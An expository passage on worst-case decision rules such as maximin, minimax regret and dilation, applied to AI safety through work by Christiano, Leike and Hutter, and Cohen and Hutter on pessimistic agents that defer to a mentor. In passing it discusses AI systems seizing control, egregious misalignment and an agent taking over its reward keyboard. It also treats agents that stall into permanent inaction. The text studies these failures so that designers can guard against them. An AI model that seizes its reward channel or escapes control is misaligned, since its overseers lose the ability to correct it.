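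The two cases can be hard to tell apart in practice. One commenter noted that software users rarely want to break a program, but their attempts to get things done with it push it into unusual conditions. Optimisation can lead to extremes without hostile intent, which is also why an agent that optimises an estimate tends to pick options whose value it has overestimated. Another commenter described developers who keep starting new training runs. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing an AI able to seize control, and the runs are independent, a thousand runs have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one.

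Many small risks can also add up without any selection. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the team that labels an AI's training data, but he thinks there may be a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each independently had a half-percent chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 39 percent. A commenter who had worked at a mortgage company said its software relied on a dozen outside services and was down very often, even though each service worked at least 95 percent of the time. If each worked exactly 95 percent of the time and failed independently, all twelve would be working only 54 percent of the time.

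These are arguments for higher estimates of the chance of failure, and an expected-value agent can accept all of them. The "security mindset" is the habit of looking for ways an attacker could break a system. A commenter who defended it described it similarly, as assigning realistic probabilities after allowing for people who may interfere on purpose.

When an opponent is cleverer than the designer, nobody can list the possible attacks, let alone estimate their probabilities. A proof that covers every attack within the opponent's power is then much more useful than an average. The designer should assume the worst about what the opponent controls, but can still use averages for everything else. For example, a thief may be able to forge a delivery robot's instructions but have no influence over whether a bridge collapses. A maximin robot that assumed the worst about both the instructions and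 the bridge would refuse to cross, which would do nothing to stop the thief.

### Losses that cannot be undone

An agent that can survive the loss in world 3 can take Bold many times and learn from experience how often that world occurs. If the first loss destroys the agent, it can never use what it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, argues that people building very powerful AI are in this position. In his view, scientists usually have unlimited time and retries, but these developers must succeed on "the first critical try".

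The alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others replied that this framing understates what people can learn from non-critical attempts. Developers can test weaker systems, or give a strong system tasks where its mistakes do little damage. How far this helps depends on whether good behaviour carries over to situations where failure would be permanent. It might not, because an AI that behaved well only because it was too weak to do otherwise would also pass the early tests.

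The expected-value rule can take permanent losses into account if the payoffs include everything the agent loses afterwards. Suppose the agent faces the three-action table every day, with a new world drawn each time, and a loss from Bold in world 3 also permanently disables it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, taking Careful every day is worth 5.75/(1 − 0.99) = 575 points. Taking Bold once gains 1.43 points on average but adds a 1 percent chance of losing the rest of that future, an average loss of about 5.7 points. The agent therefore takes Careful, although its estimate of world 3's probability hasn't changed.

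The estimate is the weak point because the agent can't refine it by running into world 3 and surviving. A long record without accidents also proves little about a rare event. If the chance of an accident were 1.7 percent per day, 100 days would still pass without one 18 percent of the time. Permanent losses therefore strengthen the argument from unreliable probabilities, and they give the designer a good reason to establish a guarantee before the agent starts work. Traps, which are situations that an agent can enter but never leave, also invalidate many of the usual proofs that a learning agent will eventually do well.

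*Low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of personal notes that draws on Christiano's work, contrasts this with a setting where single harms are acceptable. In that setting, under certain mathematical conditions, continued training can keep an agent's results close to those of the best model in hindsight. The notes also consider a catastrophe that requires 100 preconditions, each harmless by itself. An agent could satisfy them one by one and receive no penalty until the last. The notes suggest counting each precondition as a harm, which might turn one fatal mistake into a series of correctable ones, but they leave open whether this is the right way to classify the problem. Someone would also have to recognise the preconditions in advance.

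A maximin rule may be no help in avoiding permanent losses, because waiting can be irreversible too. If a doctor withholds a risky drug, the patient may die of the disease. Death is the worst case either way, so maximin ranks the two choices equally, even if the drug makes death much less likely. It also ranks Harsanyi's two jobs equally once both carry a risk of death.

### Methods that work in every case

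Researchers often study bad scenarios that they don't expect to happen. One reason Shlegeris gives is that they should work where effort does the most good. Suppose the chance that an AI project turns out safely rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as safety research advances. A little extra research then raises the chance about 25 times as much at 50 percent as at 1 or 99 percent. People who think success is likely should therefore concentrate on worlds that are worse than they expect, and people who think it unlikely should concentrate on better ones. This is an expected-value argument, and it can be a reason not to focus on the worst case.

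Another reason is generality, and here Shlegeris compares alignment with cryptography. Cryptographers ask how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. They don't believe that this usually happens. But a method that works against such an eavesdropper also works when nobody is listening, whereas a method designed for a quiet line may fail when someone is. The same holds for payoffs, since an average can't be lower than its smallest term:

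$$\min_w u(a,w)\;\le\;\sum_w p(w)\,u(a,w)$$

Any action that is good enough in the worst case is therefore good enough on average, whatever the probabilities.

Christiano applies this approach to AI in *My research methodology* (2021). He looks for training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story where the AI becomes egregiously misaligned, meaning it acts flagrantly against what its developers want. He accepts that this may be impossible, but he thinks that if it is possible, the work could go faster, because researchers can reject a proposal once they find one convincing way it could fail, without first learning how real neural networks usually behave.

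In a reply collected in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt distinguished finding the best worst-case solution from finding an acceptable one. He expects the best worst-case solution to be "unacceptably bad" in most cases. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, agreed and added that optimising for the worst case is usually easier than optimising for the average, but reaching a fixed standard in the worst case is harder than reaching it on average. In the three-action table, it is easy to see that Wait is the best worst-case action. If the standard is 5 points, Careful and Bold both reach it on average, but no action reaches it in every world.

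Steinhardt expects most worst-case assumptions to make the alignment problem impossible to solve, and he has more hope for assumptions based on evidence about how AI systems behave. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem from machine learning, which shows that no method predicts unseen data better than guessing when averaged over every possible pattern, so every method does badly on some patterns. A researcher can still assume the worst case for one part of a problem, but has to decide which part. Steinhardt tried this in a paper that made a few statistical assumptions and allowed the worst case everywhere else. He reports that the assumptions weren't realistic, which made the method too brittle in practice.

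Christiano answered that a worst-case goal can be sensible even in machine learning if it is the right goal. Nobody can guarantee accurate predictions in every world, but it is reasonable to aim for low regret in every world, which means doing almost as well as the best of a fixed group of other forecasters. An opponent who controlled the weather could make any forecaster predict badly, but over many days the forecaster could still achieve low regret. Avoiding deliberate harm also requires much less than success in every world. Christiano hoped that "having your robot not deliberately murder you" might be a similarly reasonable worst-case goal, though he wasn't sure it was feasible.

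Researchers can also make the problem easier by adding assumptions, as well as by weakening the goal. When the worst case looks hopeless, Christiano sometimes adds an assumption about the world that he thinks makes alignment possible, and discards the failure stories that violate it. A commenter on his essay complained that safety researchers are far too reluctant to do this. Each added assumption removes possible worlds from the uncertainty set, so the guarantee is easier to achieve but covers fewer of them.

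The cryptographic argument is a strong reason to seek worst-case guarantees, but it gives little support to a worst-case choice rule. A cryptographer who fails to find a secure method can report the failure and look for another way to protect the line, but an agent that follows maximin has to take the action with the highest guarantee, however low that guarantee is. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, Dalrymple says his own approach to safe AI is most likely to fail in this way, by producing a system that does nothing. He thinks designers could avoid this for some valuable tasks by specifying them narrowly. One of his examples is a robot that installs solar panels without harming animals or permanently altering existing structures, and that talks to people only from a highly structured script.

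## When worst-case rules lead to inaction

Dalrymple worries that a system designed for the worst case may do nothing. This provably happens in some decision problems but does not happen in others. Whether the system acts depends on the rule, the uncertainty set, the prior (if the agent has one) and the baseline, which here means the payoff from doing nothing. For example, maximin picks Wait in the three-action table, but it would pick Careful if the designer removed world 3 from the uncertainty set.

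### When every policy ties

Maximin sometimes gives no advice at all. Let $L$ be the lowest payoff that is possible in a problem, and suppose there is a world $w_0$ in which every policy gets $L$. No policy can do worse than $L$ anywhere, so for every policy $\pi$

$$\min_w V_w(\pi)=V_{w_0}(\pi)=L.$$

All policies then have the same worst case, and all of them are optimal under maximin.

The standard example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Each lever pays 1 point with its own unknown probability and nothing otherwise. If both probabilities can be anything from 0 to 1, then in the worst case neither lever ever pays. An agent that learns which lever is better gets 0 in that case, and so does an agent that always pulls the left lever or picks one at random, so maximin ranks them equally.

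Evidence doesn't break the tie between the levers. Suppose the left lever has paid on each of 1,000 pulls and the right lever on none. The agent can rule out a world where the left lever never pays, but not one where it pays once in a billion pulls. The lowest possible average payoff is therefore still effectively 0 for both levers.

The same tie occurs in medicine and public policy. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, point out that every treatment rule is optimal under maximin if treated and untreated patients could all have the worst possible outcome. They give this as a reason researchers often use minimax regret instead.

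When its options tie, a maximin agent may still act, but a tiny penalty for acting is enough to stop it. Suppose each pull deducts a thousandth of a point and walking away deducts nothing. Walking away scores 0 in every world, whereas pulling either lever could lose a thousandth of a point on average. A maximin agent therefore walks away, even from the lever that has just produced a reward 1,000 times in a row.

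The tie arises because the uncertainty set includes a world in which no choice matters. A designer could remove that world. If the left lever is known to pay at least 20 percent of the time and the right lever at least 10 percent, always pulling the left lever guarantees an average of 0.2 points per pull. Any policy that might pull the right lever does worse when both levers pay at their minimum rates. This breaks the tie, but maximin now requires the agent to pull the left lever forever, even if its data show that the right lever is much better.

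### Ignoring evidence

Savage objected to this in a 1951 review of Wald's work. He called minimax "ultra-pessimistic" when applied to ordinary losses, and complained that it could require people to act as if they were completely ignorant, however much relevant evidence they had. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (Manski and Tetenov, 2023) recounts that, in the same review, he proposed minimax regret as a replacement.

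Manski gave the objection a concrete form in 2004, in a study of how planners should use data from medical trials. Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, sets out a simple version. An existing treatment has a known success rate, say 50 percent. A new treatment has an unknown success rate $\beta$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Researchers give the new treatment to $N$ patients and count the successes, $n$. A rule $\delta(n)$ then sets the share of future patients who get the new treatment. The average success rate under the rule is

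$$0.5+(\beta-0.5)\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[\delta(n)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\beta[\delta(n)]$ is the average share that gets the new treatment when its true success rate is $\beta$.

Suppose the rule adopts the new treatment after at least one possible trial result. If $\beta$ is between 0 and 0.5, that result can occur, so $\mathbb{E}_\beta[\delta(n)]$ is above zero. The second term is then negative, and the average success rate is below 50 percent. A rule that never adopts the new treatment guarantees exactly 50 percent, so it is the only maximin rule, whatever the size of the trial.

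A maximin planner can give up a large potential gain to avoid a tiny potential loss. For example, a rule might adopt the new treatment if at least nine of ten trial patients recover. In the worst case, when $\beta$ is about 0.445, this rule lowers the average success rate by about 0.02 percentage points. If $\beta$ is 0.95, it raises the average from 50 percent to about 91 percent. A maximin planner rejects the rule because of the possible 0.02-point loss. An expected-value planner who thought every value of $\beta$ equally likely would adopt the new treatment after only six successes in ten, because the planner would then estimate $\beta$ at 7/12, or about 58 percent.

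*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* proves a more general theorem. Let $u_0(w)$ be the payoff from keeping the status quo in world $w$, and $u_1(w)$ the payoff from adopting a new policy. Suppose there is at least one world in which the new policy is no better than the status quo, and that

$$\inf_{w}u_0(w)=\inf_{w:\,u_1(w)\le u_0(w)}u_0(w).$$

Here "inf" means the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum if there is one. The condition requires the status quo's worst case across all worlds to be the same as its worst case across only the worlds where the new policy wouldn't help. If it holds, keeping the status quo regardless of the data is optimal under maximin.

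In worlds where the new policy is no better, no rule can beat the status quo, so no rule can guarantee more than the right-hand side. Keeping the status quo guarantees the left-hand side, which the condition makes equal to the right. The condition holds in Manski's example because the existing treatment has the same payoff in every world.

The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the data. Suppose a perfect trial revealed $\beta$ exactly, so that the planner could always choose the better treatment. The worst case would still be 50 percent, because the new treatment might be worse than the old one. Maximin would then allow the planner either to use the trial or to ignore it.

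But the condition can fail. Suppose a disease may be severe or mild. Without a drug, 10 percent of patients survive the severe form and 90 percent survive the mild form. With the drug, the figures are 60 and 80 percent. The worst case for doing nothing is now the severe form, where the drug would help, so maximin doesn't favour doing nothing. It allows the doctor to give everyone the drug, and by the same reasoning as before, no test result can improve the guarantee of 60 percent. In both examples the rule makes the evidence worthless, and the baseline determines whether the agent gets stuck doing nothing or treating everyone.

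### Never trying anything new

The planner ignored the trial data it had, but an agent that has to gather its own data may never get any. Suppose the agent faces the three-action table for 100 days, in a world that is unknown but the same every day. Taking Careful once would reveal the world, since it yields 6, 4 or −1 depending on the world. The agent could then take the best action for the remaining 99 days.

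| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait every day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Try Careful once, then take the best action | 996 | 400 | −1 |

A maximin agent waits for all 100 days, giving up as much as 996 points to avoid losing one. Reconsidering every morning wouldn't help. Wait scores 0 in every world, so the agent has learned nothing by the second day, and the worst case for Careful is still −1. The agent stays pessimistic about Careful because it never tries that action.

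There is a common cause behind this result and the planner's refusal to use the trial. Suppose a policy $\pi_0$ has its worst result in world $w^*$, and no other policy does better in $w^*$. Then for every policy $\pi$

$$\min_w V_w(\pi)\;\le\;V_{w^*}(\pi)\;\le\;V_{w^*}(\pi_0)\;=\;\min_w V_w(\pi_0),$$

so $\pi_0$ is optimal under maximin. Waiting meets this condition in world 3. A designer can use the same inequality as a check, by finding the worst world for doing nothing and asking whether any other policy would do better there. If none would, maximin permits permanent inaction, and it requires inaction if every other policy has a lower guarantee.

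A maximin agent does explore when this condition fails. Suppose one of the two levers gives a point 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It has ten pulls. If it always pulls the left lever, it could earn only 1 point on average. Suppose it instead pulls the left lever once, stays with it if it gives a point, and otherwise switches to the right lever for good. This policy earns about 8.3 points on average if the left lever is better and about 7.5 if the right one is. Its worst-case average is therefore about 7.5 points, so a maximin agent would much prefer it to never switching.

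Whether a worst-case agent explores depends on its uncertainty set, the list of worlds it considers possible, as well as on the rule. The agent experiments if every world on the list offers something worth finding. It stops experimenting if the list includes a world where experiments cost money and bring no benefit, as long lists usually do.

### Refusing free information

A maximin planner may ignore free evidence, but an agent that follows maximin expected utility may avoid it, as did the agent that preferred not to see the fair coin before betting. The underlying problem is called dilation, which occurs when an observation widens the range of probabilities an agent considers for some event, whatever the observation turns out to be.

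*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) cites an example by the statistician Peter Walley, in which someone tosses a fair coin twice but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The second toss might always match the first, for instance, or always differ from it. Before the first toss, the agent knows that the probability of the second landing heads is one half. After seeing the first toss, whether it lands heads or tails, the agent knows only that this probability is somewhere from 0 to 1.

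This can change what the agent does. In an example from Grünwald and Halpern, an agent must predict whether an event will happen. The event has a two-thirds chance of happening, and the agent loses 1 point if its prediction is wrong. For example, a delivery robot might know that a road is clear two days in three. Before predicting, it sees a signal, such as a red or green flag, but knows nothing about how the flag relates to the road.

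If the robot fixes its policy in advance, the best choice is to ignore the flag and always predict "clear", which is wrong one time in three. If it decides after seeing the flag, it has to consider every possible connection between flag and road. Whichever colour it sees, the road could be certain to be clear or certain to be blocked. The best protection against both possibilities is to toss a fair coin, which is wrong half the time whatever the flag means. Seeing the flag has therefore raised the robot's actual error rate from one third to one half, so its policy is dominated by always predicting "clear".

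The robot can also become inactive. Suppose a correct prediction earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1.1 points, and declining to predict earns 0. Before seeing the flag, the robot expects to gain 0.3 points from predicting "clear". After it sees the flag, each prediction's worst case is a certain loss of 1.1 points, and choosing between them by coin toss loses 0.05 points on average, so the robot declines to predict.

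Grünwald and Halpern explain the change with two games against an imaginary bookmaker who picks the worst distribution in the set. In the first game, the bookmaker chooses before the flag appears, and the robot should ignore the flag. In the second, the bookmaker chooses afterwards, so the flag also helps the bookmaker, possibly more than it helps the robot. A robot that makes a plan and later abandons it has switched from one game to the other. On this view, either policy is consistent as long as the robot knows which game it is playing. But in reality no bookmaker picks the distribution, and a designer who has no reason to fear such an adversary should prefer the plan with fewer errors.

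An earlier paper by the same pair, *When Ignorance is Bliss*, lists three assumptions under which ignoring a signal is the best plan. The agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions in its set, the set includes every possible relationship between the signal and the event, and the payoffs don't depend on the signal itself. The flag example meets all three. If the robot knew the flag had nothing to do with the road, the probability would stay at two thirds and no dilation would occur.

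A designer can also make the plan and the later decision agree by enlarging the set until it is rectangular, which here means that nature may combine any possible distribution for the signal with any possible response to each signal. Grünwald and Halpern prove that reconsidering after the signal is then also optimal in advance. For the robot, however, the enlarged set contains every distribution, including ones in which the road is always blocked. The robot would be consistent only because it had discarded its knowledge that the road is clear two days in three, and it would toss a coin from the start.

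Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, observe that if fair coins exist, an agent can rule out dilation only by using single probabilities instead of ranges. An agent with a single prior never expects to lose by looking at free information, since it can ignore what it sees. The problem therefore comes from combining a set of distributions with a new worst-case decision after each observation. Committing to a policy in advance removes the problem, as it did for the fair coin.

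A weaker criticism, but one that applies more widely, is that an agent following a worst-case rule may decline to pay for information. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, finds problems in which no experiment has any value to an agent that maximises its worst payoff. For an agent that minimises regret, there is always some hypothetical experiment worth paying for. Sadler also notes that even an expected-value agent would refuse to pay for some relevant experiments. An experiment is worth nothing to such an agent if no possible result would change its choice. Refusing to pay shows excessive pessimism only if the information could have led to a much better choice.

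### When doing nothing is also dangerous

Inaction is often harmful, though it was harmless in most of these examples. In the early 2000s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used this point against strong versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid any step that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. Banning a genetically modified crop may deprive very poor people of cheap food, while allowing it may damage the environment. The principle therefore forbids both choices, unless regulators overlook the dangers of one.

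Maximin doesn't have quite the same problem, because it ranks options and so always permits at least one. Suppose the three-action table had a fourth world in which Wait loses 300 points and the other actions lose nothing. Maximin would pick Careful. If all three actions lost 300 points in world 4, they would tie, as Harsanyi's two jobs did. A precautionary principle that rejected any action with a possible loss of 300 points would instead forbid all three. Whether worst-case reasoning leads to inaction therefore depends on the baseline and on whether the designer listed the ways waiting could go wrong.

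Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, is more sympathetic to maximin. He thinks that Knightian uncertainty is real, though rare in its pure form, and that decision theorists haven't ruled out using maximin under it. He also rejects the common objection that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because that objection, like Harsanyi's example of the flight to Chicago, relies on a known, tiny chance of disaster.

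In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on the conditions under which Rawls defended a worst-case rule: probabilities are unavailable, the alternatives could have intolerable results, and the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Gardiner's example is a choice between one option that leads either to $100 or to being shot, and another that leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, few people would risk being shot for an extra $50.

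Sunstein replies that such cases are close to trivial, because the precaution costs almost nothing. Real precautions can be very expensive, rule out large benefits, and create new dangers that are just as uncertain. One of his examples is artificial intelligence, where eliminating the worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He also asks readers to imagine a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards, each of which could cause a catastrophe with unknown probability. If removing each hazard took 1 percent of the society's income, the society would have no income left after removing 100 of them.

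He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much the agent gives up by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring annual net benefits of $2 billion at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin would require banning it, but a regulator who could easily absorb the loss might reasonably allow it. This comparison requires payoffs but no probabilities. In the three-action table, it favours Careful over Wait, because Careful risks 1 point for a possible gain of 6. It also favours Careful over Bold, because Bold risks another 199 points for a possible gain of at most 4 more.

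This is a sensible way to identify excessive caution, but it works only when the stakes clearly differ in size. Sunstein admits he has no solution when both the benefits and the harms could be anything from zero to enormous. He describes the essay's closing paragraphs as something like a request for help from decision theorists.

### Expected-value agents can be paralysed too

Replacing maximin with the expected-value rule doesn't guarantee that an agent will act. Manski notes that some priors also lead a planner to ignore trial data. Suppose the planner starts out as confident that the new treatment fails as it would be after seeing 99 failures and no successes. Ten successes in a ten-patient trial would raise its estimate of the success rate to only about 10 percent, so no result from that trial could change its choice. Changing it would take 100 successes in a row. If the planner also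 had to run the trial on its own patients, at some risk to them, it would see almost no point in starting.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves a much stronger result about AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI maximises its expected future reward. Before observing anything, it gives some weight to every environment that a computer program could generate. These weights form a universal prior. There are many universal priors, because the weights depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers use it as a theoretical model of a very capable agent.

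Take any policy $\pi$ that a computer could carry out, such as "do nothing". Let $\xi$ be the agent's original weighted mixture of environments. Leike and Hutter construct a further environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever departs from $\pi$, its reward is 0 forever, which they call going to hell. For a small positive number $\varepsilon$, the new mixture is

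$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This still gives some weight to every environment, so it counts as a universal prior. They call it the dogmatic prior.

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts of the mixture predict exactly the same observations. No experience can therefore count for or against hell. The relative weight of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, and that of $\xi$ at $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. On a scale where 1 means the highest reward at every step, leaving the policy is worth at most

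$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon.$$

The agent follows $\pi$ if the expected value of doing so is more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, for example, the agent gives hell a weight of about 91 percent, so it expects any action other than doing nothing to be worth at most 0.09. It would therefore keep doing nothing for an expected value of 0.15, even if another action would in fact bring the highest possible reward.

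The agent deviates from $\pi$ only if it expects almost no reward from following it. Leike and Hutter also show that a suitable dogmatic prior can bring AIXI's overall performance in any environment arbitrarily close to that of $\pi$, however bad $\pi$ is. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not the results of actions it never takes. The maximin agent that always took Wait had the same problem.

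Leike and Hutter construct an even stranger prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Before each of the agent's actions takes effect, the environment scrambles it with a random digit, so every action has the same chance of producing each result. Every policy is then optimal, just as every policy tied under maximin when it was possible that neither lever would pay. They consider this prior unnatural because it has to be rebuilt for a longer lifetime.

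The theorem shows that an agent can consider every computable possibility, reason perfectly, and still be paralyzed. It doesn't show that expected-value agents are usually timid, because nobody would choose exactly this dogmatic prior by accident. The agent's fear of hell may even be correct, because real environments can contain traps, and an agent that tested every frightening possibility would eventually fall into one. Adding deliberate exploration or optimism to AIXI, as Leike and Hutter suggest, can correct a false fear, but it is dangerous if the fear is true.

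The prior causes the paralysis here, but only because it puts a great deal of weight on hell. If doing nothing is worth 0.15 and hell has a weight of only 1 percent, the agent will try any action worth more than about 0.152 in the ordinary environment. If these were the only two environments, a maximin agent would keep doing nothing however small the weight on hell was. If it considered AIXI's full list of environments, it would have no preference between actions, because in one of them the reward is 0 whatever the agent does.

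## Pessimistic agents designed for safety

An agent that guards against the worst case in every world it considers possible may do nothing at all. To prevent this, a designer has to shorten the agent's list of possible worlds or change how the agent uses it. The AI researchers Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed an agent that ignores the least likely worlds and can ask a mentor for help. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who writes online as Diffractor) developed infra-Bayesianism. An infra-Bayesian agent weighs its hypotheses by probability and assumes the worst only about what each hypothesis leaves open.

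### Ignoring the least likely worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that starts with a list of world-models and a prior probability for each. A world-model predicts the next observation and reward from the agent's next action and everything that has happened so far. After each observation, the agent updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then goes down the list from the most probable model to the least, keeping each one until the models it has kept have a combined probability above β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Finally, it follows the policy with the best worst case among those models:

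$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu\in M_\beta}V_\nu(\pi)$$

Here $M_\beta$ is the set of models the agent kept, and $V_\nu(\pi)$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ from now on if $\nu$ is the true world. Cohen and Hutter call the worst of these returns the policy's pessimistic value.

In the three-action table, the agent picks Bold with β = 0.5, because world 1 has a probability of 90 percent and the agent needs to keep no other world. With β = 0.95 it also keeps world 2. The worst payoffs are then 4 for Careful, 2 for Bold and 0 for Wait, so it picks Careful. With β = 0.995 it must also keep world 3, and it picks Wait.

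The cut-off depends on the probabilities of the worlds, not on the size of a loss. At β = 0.95 the agent would still pick Careful if Careful lost a million points in world 3 instead of one. The choice also depends on how finely the designer divides up the worlds. If the designer splits world 1 into 100 versions that differ only in irrelevant details, each has a probability of 0.9 percent, and world 3, at 1 percent, ranks above all of them. The agent then has to keep world 3 even at β = 0.5, so it picks Wait.

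### When the agent asks its mentor

A pessimistic agent seldom experiments, and the agent that waited for 100 days never found out which world it was in. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, which may be a person or a policy that the designer already trusts. At each step the agent can defer to the mentor, which then chooses the action. The agent randomly draws a world-model and a model of the mentor's behaviour, using its current probabilities for each, and calculates the return that the modelled mentor would get in that world. It defers if this return exceeds its own best pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin. It also defers whenever every option has a pessimistic value of zero, which is the worst possible because rewards run from 0 to 1.

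This can break the deadlock in the 100-day problem. Suppose the agent knows that the mentor always takes Careful, payoffs are rescaled so that −200 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, and returns are measured as daily averages. With β = 0.995 and a margin equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, which is Cohen and Hutter's example, the agent has about a 1.4 percent chance of deferring each day and about a 75 percent chance of deferring at least once in 100 days. When it defers, it learns from Careful's payoff which world it is in and takes the best action from then on. In world 1, that action is Bold, which the mentor never took.

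Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its mentor. With probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V_\mu(\pi^\beta)-V_\mu(\pi^m)\right]\ge 0,$$

where $\mu$ is the true world, $\pi^\beta$ is the pessimistic policy, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and both values are measured from the agent's situation at time $t$. They also prove that the probability of deferring shrinks to zero.

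If the mentor kept doing noticeably better than the agent, the agent would keep deferring often enough to see what the mentor's actions lead to. Models that predicted these results badly would become improbable, and the remaining models would come to agree on the value of the mentor's policy. The pessimistic value of copying the mentor would then be close to its true value. Since the agent picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value, it would choose one at least as good as the mentor's.

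The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, heads and tails. Heads earns 1 point and tails earns half a point. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

### Respecting precedent

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be any event that a program can recognise quickly enough from the agent's history and its next action. The designer doesn't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with a probability of at least

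$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time. If $E$ ever happens, the mentor chose the action that first brought it about.

In this formula, $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world. The constant $c_E$ is the ratio of prior probabilities $w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$, where $\mu_E$ is an imaginary copy of the true world that behaves identically until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until $E$ happens, both models predict the same observations, so no evidence can change this ratio.

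The models the agent drops have a combined probability below 1 − β, so if the copy's current probability is higher than that, the agent must have kept it. In that case, any policy that would cause $E$ at the next step has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent prefers a policy with a positive pessimistic value, and defers to the mentor if there is none.

This argument can fail only if misleading evidence makes the true world look so improbable that its copy drops out of the set. That seldom happens, because the inverse of the true model's probability doesn't rise on average as evidence comes in. By Doob's inequality, the chance that this inverse ever grows $c$-fold is therefore at most $1/c$. Setting $c$ to $c_E w(\mu)/(1-\beta)$ gives the bound.

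The product $c_E w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the copy. The designer therefore needs 1 − β to be much smaller than that probability. If the true world has a prior probability of 1 percent and its copy 0.1 percent, β = 0.999 gives no guarantee, and a 95 percent guarantee requires β = 0.99995.

Leike and Hutter used almost the same device to paralyse AIXI, with a prior in which leaving a fixed policy leads to hell. The pessimistic agent's list of worlds contains a separate hell for every simple event that hasn't happened yet, and the mentor can rule out the false ones by causing those events without harm. But the theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so a β high enough to stop the agent from causing some new disaster also stops it from making an equally simple improvement, unless the mentor makes it first. In the 100-day problem, the agent could go on to take Bold only because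 none of its three worlds made the first use of Bold fatal.

### How much the guarantees depend on

Cohen and Hutter's proofs require the true world to be one of the agent's models. Including every world that a computer program could simulate makes this assumption nearly harmless, but then no real computer could run the agent. Cohen and Hutter present the design as an ideal for practical systems to approximate. Their performance results are also asymptotic, so they put no limit on how long the agent takes to match its mentor. Traps rule out the usual finite-time bounds on regret in such general environments.

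The prior probabilities matter too. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true world is already quite probable when the agent takes over. This raises $w(\mu)$ but doesn't change $c_E$, which is likely to be tiny for a catastrophe that takes a long program to recognise.

The agent is only as safe as its mentor, and a mentor who is safe alone may not be safe when sharing control. In the coin-tossing example, an observer watching the choices might become 99 percent certain that the coin isn't fair. This would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but Cohen and Hutter show that it is certain to happen with the agent in charge, whatever the value of β. By their theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to make the choice that finally convinces the observer, so it must usually bring the observer close to certainty and leave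 the mentor to make the last toss. If the event were a disaster, the theorem would still hold, but the disaster would happen anyway.

In an informal appendix, Cohen and Hutter argue that pessimism could also discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose an operator types the reward at a keyboard. In one model, the reward is the number typed, and in another it is the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out which model is right. An agent pessimistic enough to keep both models would expect little reward from taking over the keyboard, because the second model predicts that the operator would be dissatisfied. They regard this as a plausible motive for their design but do not claim to have proved it.

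### Asking for help with fewer computations

The comparison with the mentor misses some failures because it starts from the agent's current situation. An agent that has fallen into a trap passes the test if the mentor would do no better from there. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a problem they call Heaven or Hell. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. An agent that enters Hell is "optimal" from then on, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

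A stricter test is to start the agent and the mentor from the same place and compare their total rewards. In 2019 Kosoy proved a bound of this kind for problems with traps, a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues note that the mentor doesn't have to be very good. If the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent still approaches the best possible reward. However, Kosoy's agent has to compute Bayesian probabilities. It can also eventually ask the mentor about every state because there are finitely many, but a real-world agent may never be in exactly the same situation twice.

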